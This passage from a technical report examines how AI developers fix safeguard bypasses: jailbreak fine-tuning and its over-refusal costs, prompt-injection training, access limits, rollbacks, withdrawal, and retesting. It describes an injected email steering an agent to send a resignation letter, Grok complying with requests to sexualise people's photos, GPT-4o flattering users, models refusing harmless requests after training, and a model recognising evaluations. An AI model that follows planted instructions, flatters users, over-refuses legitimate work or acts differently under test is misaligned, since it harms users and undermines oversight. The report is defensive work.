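Irpan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on a commercial model. They started with harmful requests from a public benchmark, wrapped them in several kinds of jailbreak text, and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, were:

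| Training | Attack success on ClearHarm | Attack success on WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered on XSTest | Harmless requests answered on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Supervised, using its own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Supervised, using an older Gemini model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

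About a thousand examples were enough to stop most of the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests look like jailbreaks, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower. The researchers added no harmless examples because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that a suitable mix would reduce over-refusal. The tests included both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the researchers don't report separate results for the unfamiliar ones.

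After supervised training on its own refusals, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU. The original model had scored 90.3% in the paper's sycophancy experiments, so the training may have lowered its score by about five points. The paper doesn't make this comparison. Two smaller Google models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, showed no such drop.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much harmless data helps. They trained a LoRA module for Llama-3-8B on the 1,194 hardest jailbreak prompts. This cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks from 22% to 84%, and refusals of plain harmless requests from 4.5% to 32%. A control module trained only on ordinary harmless requests caused a much smaller increase, so most of the increase in refusals came from the jailbreak examples.

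When the researchers added one harmless look-alike to the training data for every jailbreak prompt, attack success was 5.1% and refusals of look-alikes fell to 49%, still more than twice the original rate. On jailbreaks from a different collection, WildGuardMix, attack success was 2.9%, down from 3.2% before any training, so the mixed version had lost almost all its benefit there. The paper reports no general capability score.

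The results can be worse when a developer targets a single technique. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair several open models against a technique that disguises a harmful request by changing its wording slightly. They compared two mixes of supervised fine-tuning data, labelled 5/95 and 30/70, apparently the percentages of refusal and general data. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the 5/95 mix reduced attack success only from 51% to 47%. The 30/70 mix reduced it to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of the harmless requests on the hard part of OR-Bench, up from 12.9%, while its MMLU score barely changed.

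On Google's Gemma-2-9B, both mixes stopped the attack completely, but the model's MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 43.1% with the first and 65.1% with the second. A recipe that is too weak for one model can therefore severely damage another. Park and colleagues' own method locates the attention heads involved in the bypass and temporarily rescales them during fine-tuning. It cut attack success on Qwen to 8% and preserved the MMLU score, but refusals on the hard OR-Bench requests still rose to 70.5%.

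### Training against attacks that adapt

Google and OpenAI have both used adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker usually isn't the user, but the training works in a similar way.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google prepared the data for Gemini 2.5. Staff created varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, then inserted thousands of automatically generated attacks that worked. To get good responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user asked. Training on these responses taught the model to respond that way.

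Google then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. They had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when an automated attacker developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best of them succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task, only slightly below the 100% on Gemini 2.0. In an email task, the same method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference.

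Adding the warning to the fine-tuned model's prompt reduced the attack success rate in the calendar task to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Google suggests that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made the attacks harder to stop.

OpenAI has used this kind of training to repair a deployed product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the agent in the Atlas browser. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users and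 strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It gave no attack success rates from before or after the change, and said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Why a changed model takes longer to release

Changing the weights can affect any answer, so the developer has to repeat the evaluations it ran on the old model, including tests of coding, factual knowledge, dangerous capabilities and earlier bypasses. Arif and colleagues cite long validation cycles as one reason full retraining is unsuitable for frequent fixes. A small add-on takes less compute to train and is easier to remove, but it needs the same checks. Gupta and colleagues' module changed only a small number of parameters, yet it made the model refuse most of the harmless look-alikes.

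Broad tests can miss this kind of damage. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) pairs each known jailbreak failure with 19 harmful variants and ten harmless requests of similar wording or structure. It tests methods that alter a model's activations at runtime rather than fine-tuning it, but the same measurements would suit a fine-tuned model. One method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but reduced the model's answer rate on the similar harmless requests by 26.3 points.

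The developer may also have to retrain its probes to match the new weights, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that this can be quick. Until the probes are retrained, the fix could weaken a classifier that was working.

Fine-tuning also calls for caution because customers may have spent months adjusting their prompts and software to the model's behavior, and a small change in when it refuses or how it formats an answer can break them. A staged release, first to staff, then to a small share of traffic and then to everyone, gives the developer a chance to notice such problems. If the developer lets customers stay on the old version for stability, the bypass will still work on that version.

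### Fixing it now or in the next release

Fine-tuning makes most sense when other safeguards can't stop the bypass. An attacker may disguise a request or its answer so that a small classifier detects nothing harmful, but the main model has to interpret the request to answer it. Training can teach the model to refuse at that point. The protection is also in the weights, so it applies in every product and on every cloud platform that runs the new version. A developer that publishes its weights may have no other kind of fix to offer, although users can keep the old copy or train the refusals away.

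If classifiers already block the bypass on a hosted model, the developer has good reason to wait and fine-tune against it in the next version. The developer can then train on all the bypasses found since the last version, balance them against general data and run one set of evaluations. This avoids a series of separate fixes that may undo each other, and customers have to adapt only once. Until the next version is released, however, the existing model relies on its outer safeguards, so one further classifier failure would reopen the bypass.

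If the fix waits for the next release, the release schedule determines how long the known weakness stays in the model. In 2025, Arif and colleagues assumed that vendors release major versions once or twice a year, which would leave the weakness in place for months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than six months after Fable 5. A separate fine-tuning run is harder to justify when the next release is close, unless the bypass is severe and the classifiers can't reliably stop it.

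## Restricting access, rolling back and withdrawing a model

If a bypass is severe, the developer may restrict what people can do with the model until retraining or fine-tuning produces a fix. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes restrictions for hosted models, from blocking single users to shutting a model down, which a developer can combine to suit the incident. Its example scenarios are hypothetical, so the evidence on how these measures work comes mostly from real incidents, few of which involved a jailbreak.

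### Turning off one feature or tool

The mildest step is to disable the part of the product that the bypass depends on, such as web browsing, code execution, image editing or customer fine-tuning. This helps most with agents, because a model that can't run code or contact other systems may still write an exploit but can't carry out the attack itself. Turning off tools does little to prevent harm that comes from the text of the answer.

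Disabling a feature can take minutes if engineers have already built a separate switch for it. Otherwise, they have to write and test one during the incident. Everyone who used the feature for ordinary work loses it, and customers' software that relies on it may fail.

Google's pause of Gemini's image tool is an early example of restricting access, although the fault was in the model's ordinary behaviour rather than a safeguard bypass. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February 2024 that Google had paused the tool after it misrepresented the race of historical figures. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused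 some harmless prompts.

Google turned off only images of people, in a feature that was three weeks old, and promised extensive testing before restoring them. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates their return to 28 August, six months later. Google offered them first to paying users, in English, according to its *New in Gemini*. A developer that turns off a feature for what looks like a quick repair should warn customers that it may be unavailable for months.

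### Sending one subject to a weaker model

Some products, including Fable 5, already send blocked requests to an older model. During an incident, the developer can extend this fallback to every request on a subject, such as virology, whether or not the request looks harmful. A subject is probably easier for a classifier to detect than a user's intent, so the wider rule should catch some variants of the bypass that the ordinary classifier misses. It won't catch an attacker who can disguise the subject, and it achieves little if the older model can give the same harmful help.

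If the routing already exists, the developer only has to change its configuration. The rule mostly affects specialists such as virologists, who get worse answers for as long as it lasts. Most other users notice nothing.

Before a developer can switch users to a weaker model, that model has to be running already, with enough spare capacity for the extra traffic, and customers need to have tested their software with it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that some substitutions break applications. For example, a model that accepts less text at once will reject long prompts written for the newer model. They want developers to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on fallbacks, which may include ordinary software or human operators.

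### Limiting access to verified users

An allowlist keeps the model available to approved users and cuts off everyone else. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

An allowlist stops anonymous attackers and most people who learned the technique from a public post, but not an approved user with bad intentions or someone who has taken over an approved account. In another of the paper's scenarios, the developer withdraws its model completely instead of using an allowlist, because attackers have a powerful leaked model that could help them break into approved accounts.

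Switching to an existing allowlist is quick, but a developer that starts one after the bypass may need days or weeks to check applicants. In the meantime, the restriction excludes legitimate users who haven't yet applied or can't easily prove who they are. Companies that build on the API complicate these checks because the developer knows the company but usually not its users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers may need identity checks and data-sharing rules to cover those users.

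Some developers may be tempted to require payment instead of verifying users, since a paid account is harder to keep anonymous. xAI tried this in January 2026.

### Grok's image limits in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get Grok to undress people in photographs simply by asking, so this was a missing safeguard rather than a jailbreak. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built". She cites an estimate that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

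Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). That Friday, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. According to DW, the restriction was meant to prevent anonymous abuse.

TechSpot reported that the new limit stopped only free users who made their request in a public reply to Grok. These users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in its app. Nothing had changed in the separate Grok app.

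Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January. Late that day, X announced stricter measures, according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as free users, and would block the generation of such images where they were illegal.

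These measures left gaps too. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button, and staff at The Verge managed to undress people in photos. X's statement hadn't mentioned the standalone Grok site.

Reuters then tested Grok more systematically, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, without requesting full nudity. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

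On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. Compliance fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance, and xAI didn't answer questions about whether it had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in such numbers. The limits seem to have reduced the spread of the images on X more than people's ability to make them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found such content still on the platform.

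Ofcom welcomed X's measures but continued to investigate, and the European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that by 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found a separate flaw in X's age checks for pornography, which X corrected. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't currently investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation.

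The Commission had still not finished its investigation in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules would work better than enforcing the existing ones. She points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the platform.

Each of xAI's limits covered only some of the ways to reach the image editor. Before announcing a restriction, staff need to list every button, app, website and API that leads to the capability and try each one from an ordinary account. The reporters did much the same within a day or two.

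### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version. It works best when an update introduced the fault, because the version before the update shouldn't have it. But many bypasses exploit a weakness older than the latest update, and the earlier model may share it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing one or more previous versions as well if it is unclear whether a rollback would solve the problem.

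The earlier model's safeguards may also be weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused far fewer of OpenAI's high-risk biology prompts than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had rolled back from Astra to Sol to stop a single bypass, many older attacks would again have got past the model's own refusals, leaving the outer safeguards to stop them. A rollback can still reduce the danger if the earlier model can't do the harmful task well.

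A developer that rolls back to an older model should also restore the classifiers, thresholds and system prompt it tested with that model, because activation classifiers are tuned to one model. The developer must then test this combination against the new bypass. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes tools that could automatically return a system to a "known-safe" checkpoint, but a checkpoint that was safe against earlier attacks may not be safe now.

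A developer cannot roll back to an old version that it has deleted or no longer has servers for, or that customers' systems can no longer run on. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the operator would have to restore the ability to roll back before the AI could continue any safety-relevant work. In practice, a developer would need to keep the previous version ready for some time after each release, which takes up expensive hardware.

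Copies of a model on other companies' clouds need changing too, and these changes can lag. According to FAUN.dev's timeline of an infrastructure fault in Claude, Anthropic fixed its routing logic on 4 September 2025, but the fix was not complete on Google's Vertex AI until 16 September and on Amazon Bedrock until 18 September. This was a quality problem, and companies would presumably move faster to stop a dangerous bypass. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs its service on three hardware platforms, which is a further complication.

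An attacker can switch to any cloud copy of the model that still has the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that oblige any partner holding a model's weights to carry out the developer's restrictions. Some arrangements of this kind now exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a Google Cloud addendum with specific procedures for granting and revoking access to designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

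### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed timeline of a rollback. The fault was sycophancy, meaning that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Nobody had bypassed a safeguard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
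| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because this was quick and could reduce much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

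The faulty model was therefore fully live for about three days before the rollback began, and recognising the problem took longer than reversing it. When OpenAI tested the update before release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

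User ratings were a poor guide because people often like being flattered. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A developer that monitors only complaints and satisfaction scores after a release could also miss a bypass, since someone who has just obtained prohibited help has no reason to complain.

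The rollback also removed the rest of the update, which included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the fault. Undoing everything was faster than working out which part to remove. It was also fairly safe, since millions of people had been using the previous version only days earlier. A developer that has to go back several months has much less assurance that the rollback is safe.

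OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. These measures could catch a faulty update earlier, but they wouldn't speed up a rollback.

### The argument over withdrawal

Withdrawing a hosted model from all users is the most certain way to prevent future misuse, because it stops the bypass and every variant of it, including those nobody has found. Staff don't have to understand the technique or rely on an untested fix. However, withdrawal can't retrieve harmful answers that people already have, and it is complete only once every cloud partner has switched off its copies.

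Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people depended on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Fable 5 was only a few days old when Anthropic withdrew it after a US government order, as CNAS recounts. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate much longer once other companies have built a model into their products.

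The main argument against withdrawal is that nearly all the people it affects have done nothing wrong. Their applications stop working, and in some industries the disruption could cause deaths or serious economic harm. The developer loses revenue and may permanently lose customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that withdraws a dangerous model can therefore lose business to a less cautious one.

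Some of those customers, and some of the attackers, may also move to a model with weaker safeguards. When other public models already give the same help, as Anthropic found with the outputs in the Fable 5 report, withdrawing one achieves little. This objection to restricting access is much weaker for Grok's image editing, because three leading rivals refused the Reuters requests. xAI could have turned off editing of real people entirely without withdrawing Grok, and most users would have had no equally permissive mainstream chatbot to turn to. Specialised apps for undressing people existed, but users would have had to look for one.

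Defenders of withdrawal can answer that users can recover from a temporary loss of service, while a successful attack with a biological weapon may do permanent harm. They have the stronger case when one harmful answer could do great damage and no narrower restriction reliably blocks the bypass. If an attacker would need many answers over several weeks, the developer probably has time to try an allowlist or a fallback first. Having these intermediate options also makes a developer more likely to act, since it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everyone out.

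O'Brien and colleagues suggest ways to make caution less costly for developers. Developers could share the losses from withdrawing a model through a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use, or governments could make companies liable if they fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. Developers can also write exceptions into their contracts so that guarantees of continuous service don't push them to restore a model too early.

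Someone also needs the authority to act. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The paper compares this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. Giving more people this authority makes delay less likely but mistaken shutdowns more likely, so the plan has to specify what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown.

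Practice helps as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA that mentions rolling back a model and ending its availability, and calls for regular safety drills. Preparation still seems patchy. *AI Security Priorities* found in July 2026 that existing incident plans weren't designed for the specific risks of frontier AI, and called for standard plans that companies had tested in practice.

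### What remains possible when the weights are public

None of these steps works directly on a model that other people have downloaded, although its developer can stop distributing the faulty version and warn users. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason and advise developers to consider other ways of giving researchers access. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

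Companies that run the copies still have some control. Most large-scale deployments use rented computing power, so a cloud provider could detect a harmful service, identify the customer and shut it down, whoever developed the model. A company that offers an open model through its own API can also put filters in front of it. Ansari notes that such external controls may still work even if someone has trained the model not to refuse. However, an uncooperative company can remove them.

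Large models need a lot of computing power, which keeps many users dependent on such companies. This dependence weakens as developers compress capable models to fit on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that when a model runs on someone's own machine without network supervision, no shared system can monitor it. The only technical control left in his scheme is control over the chips, and it would have to be in place before the bypass appeared. Without that control, defenders can only protect the likely targets.

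## Testing whether the fix works and what it has broken

After changing a safeguard, a developer has to check whether the bypass still works and which harmless requests now fail. Replaying the reported attack takes minutes, while a campaign by skilled attackers can take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quickest test and move on to slower ones if the fix holds.

### Replaying the reported attack

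Staff first send the reported prompt to the repaired system many times, because a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. They should also send it to the old version under the same settings, to see how much of any fall in attack success comes from the fix. Suppose staff have 200 attack prompts that each work half the time. They run each prompt once and keep the 100 or so that succeed. If they replay those 100 against the same unrepaired system, only about 50 will succeed, so attack success will seem to have fallen from 100% to 50% without any fix.

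A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. The test account may have hit a rate limit, or a stopgap may still be blocking the prompt, so staff need to check what blocked the request. If an answer gets through, they have to judge whether it would help an attacker, since some bypass techniques make the model's answers too poor to be useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which staff replayed the best universal bypass from the company's automated red-teaming on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further mitigations.

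To succeed in this test, the attacker had to complete a task while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of tool calls, which is a more realistic measure than counting refusals. But the 0% result applies only to that one attack. A successful replay shows that the fix has failed, but a reworded prompt may still work even when the replay doesn't.

### How much a clean result rules out

Even for the exact prompt, a run of failures can't prove that the success rate is zero. Let p be the true chance of success per attempt and n the number of independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible rate, staff look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

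(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, staff can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 0.99%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit. A single success would raise it to about 1.6%.

Attackers can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate per attempt can let them through. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

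| Attempts in the test, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Staff can automate 30,000 attempts with a short prompt, but that many are hardly practical with an agent task that takes hours. Test sizes therefore differ, and a reported rate of 0% is much stronger evidence after thousands of tasks than after a hundred.

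These figures assume the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Someone who tries many different prompts will probably find one that works, and once they post it online, everyone else can succeed on the first attempt.

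The same problem affects the test itself. If the 300 attempts were 30 runs each of ten wordings, and success depends mainly on the wording, staff have about ten independent observations, and as many as 26% of possible wordings might still work. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed. Account suspensions lower their overall chance of success by cutting a series of attempts short.

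Testing several fixes also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. If a bypass still works 1% of the time after a fix, the fix has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-attempt test with no successful bypasses. If staff try ten such fixes in turn, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. They should therefore confirm a pass with a second set of attempts. They also need a rule for when to stop testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

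### Variants and the limits of a fixed test set

If the replay fails every time, staff try variants, such as rewordings, translations and the same approach applied to other prohibited requests. They can generate these the same way as training examples, but they have to keep the two sets apart, because a safeguard will do well on examples it was trained on. For a harder test, staff can leave one whole kind of variation, such as a language, out of the training data and check whether the fix still covers it.

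A fix that blocks new variants probably works on more than the reported prompt. But testing with a preset list of attacks still overstates the protection, because attackers who get a refusal change the prompt and try again. In Google's prompt injection tests, most replayed attacks failed against Gemini 2.5, while an attacker that adapted to the model nearly always succeeded in one task.

Fixed test sets also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so these evaluations have little room to measure further improvement. The company trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and found that its previous models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections.

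A fixed set is still useful for comparing two versions of a system, because both are tested on the same prompts. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better, but it doesn't mean that 91.5% of future attacks will fail.

### Retesting with people who know about the fix

In an adaptive retest, skilled people learn what the developer changed and try to get around it. The people who found the bypass are an obvious choice because they know why it worked and which other approaches almost worked. But they may keep returning to their favourite methods, so it helps to add testers who have never seen the technique.

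For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations, which worked for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They used an API endpoint that mirrored the product's behaviour. They could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each request. OpenAI improved the safeguards as findings came in, and says it mitigated every finding before launch.

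Ordinary attackers don't get this feedback, so a technique that testers find in a day might take an outsider much longer. The extra access is still worth giving, because testers who know which safeguard stopped them can concentrate on the weakest one, and the developer learns about the weakness sooner.

When an adaptive retest finds nothing, the result depends heavily on who did the testing and what they counted as a success. Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met the criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour OpenAI's policies prohibit and leave the model able to do the task. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks. OpenAI would have missed these if it had relied on the outside testers alone.

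### What the UK institute found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models are among the best public examples of retesting. AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. The bypass also worked in agentic settings with many turns. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

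OpenAI also reported that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It described those campaigns separately from AISI's work, so this result can't replace the missing retest.

AISI and OpenAI worked through several rounds on GPT-5.6, with the institute reporting jailbreaks and the company improving the system in response. AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI's system card gives these outcomes:

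- **What AISI found:** It identified universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They appeared to leave its performance on public hacking benchmarks intact.
- **What OpenAI did:** By launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported.
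- **What AISI expected:** It thought that further red-teaming would turn up similar jailbreaks.

The card doesn't give the number of rounds or separate results for each, so outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreaks became harder to find as OpenAI improved the system. Each time OpenAI stopped the reported attacks, AISI found another. AISI's forecast suggests that it didn't think OpenAI had blocked this whole class of technique. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that severe harm takes a chain of steps, which other safeguards would interrupt.

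### When the tested system is not the deployed one

The GPT-5.5 case shows that a small administrative fault can invalidate an expensive test. Developers can reduce the risk by recording the exact model version, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds and account permissions, and comparing that record with the live system before testers begin. They can also check that the new safeguard is running by sending a harmless test request that only it should block.

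Some tests deliberately use a different configuration from the deployed product. In a biosecurity project with AISI, OpenAI provided prototype safeguards and models with certain guardrails removed, and it switched off selected mitigations so that testers could examine one component at a time. This helps locate a weakness but doesn't measure how hard the finished product is to bypass, so the developer has to repeat the attack with all safeguards switched on.

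A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When OpenAI reran past coding work with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. These measurements didn't concern jailbreaks, but a model that suspects a test might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker. Prompts copied closely from real conversations should reduce this problem, although OpenAI's rerun used real work and didn't eliminate it.

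### Attacker time as a second measure

Success rates are less useful at either extreme. After a fix, the known attack may succeed 0% of the time, while experts with enough time still break every system they test. Davies, a researcher at AISI, reported in December 2025 that the institute's testers had always found a way past the safeguards, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The earlier and later versions both count as broken, even though the later one is much harder to attack.

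How long a jailbreak takes can also show which parts of a system are well protected. In the same talk, Davies said a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours and one for other kinds of harmful content took 10 minutes. After a fix, a developer can ask testers to record how long they take to regain the prohibited capability, then compare that with how long it took before the fix.

The comparison only works if the testers have similar skills, tools and access both times. People who already know the system should get faster, so the fix may still have helped even if the second bypass takes no longer than the first. If testers give up after 40 hours, the developer learns only that a bypass takes those people more than 40 hours. Automation can also suddenly change how long a bypass takes. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the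 best-defended systems.

Measures of computing use have similar problems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported about 200,000 for one measured portion of the work. The later test wasn't necessarily weaker, because the smaller figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, which OpenAI says had become more efficient.

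Cost in dollars combines labour and computing, and on FAR.AI's leaderboard it varied more than a hundredfold between models. None of these measures reflects the danger once someone publishes a working prompt, because the next attacker can copy it almost for free.

### Every product and long agent tasks

A fix can work in one product and be missing from another. Anthropic found that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and dealt with most of this by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai. A tester who used the API without that prompt would not see the improvement. Anthropic was also working on a training fix for future models, which would apply on both Claude.ai and the API.

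Monitoring can differ between interfaces as well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a system that looks for agents acting outside their instructions and can pause them, but it doesn't apply this system to its older Chat Completions API. Some requests to the newer Responses API carry no persistent identifier, so the system can check them individually but can't connect them into a single task or pause that task automatically. A similar gap in misuse monitoring would let a repaired bypass keep working through one interface, so staff need to run the attack through each one.

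Long agent tasks need a separate test because an attacker has to get past the safeguards at many steps. Suppose a safeguard has an independent 2% chance of catching each step in a harmful 200-step task, and one block ends the task. The agent would finish only about 1.8% of such tasks (0.98²⁰⁰). If the agent can resume after a block, the same safeguard may hardly slow it down. Testing single answers wouldn't distinguish these cases.

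For this reason, when outside testers found a technique that worked on several examples, OpenAI tried it on longer benchmarks. The company gives the highest priority to blocking jailbreaks that work throughout a long task. Staff also have to let the agent run long enough. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a test with a low limit could make a surviving bypass look harmless.

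### Measuring what the fix has broken

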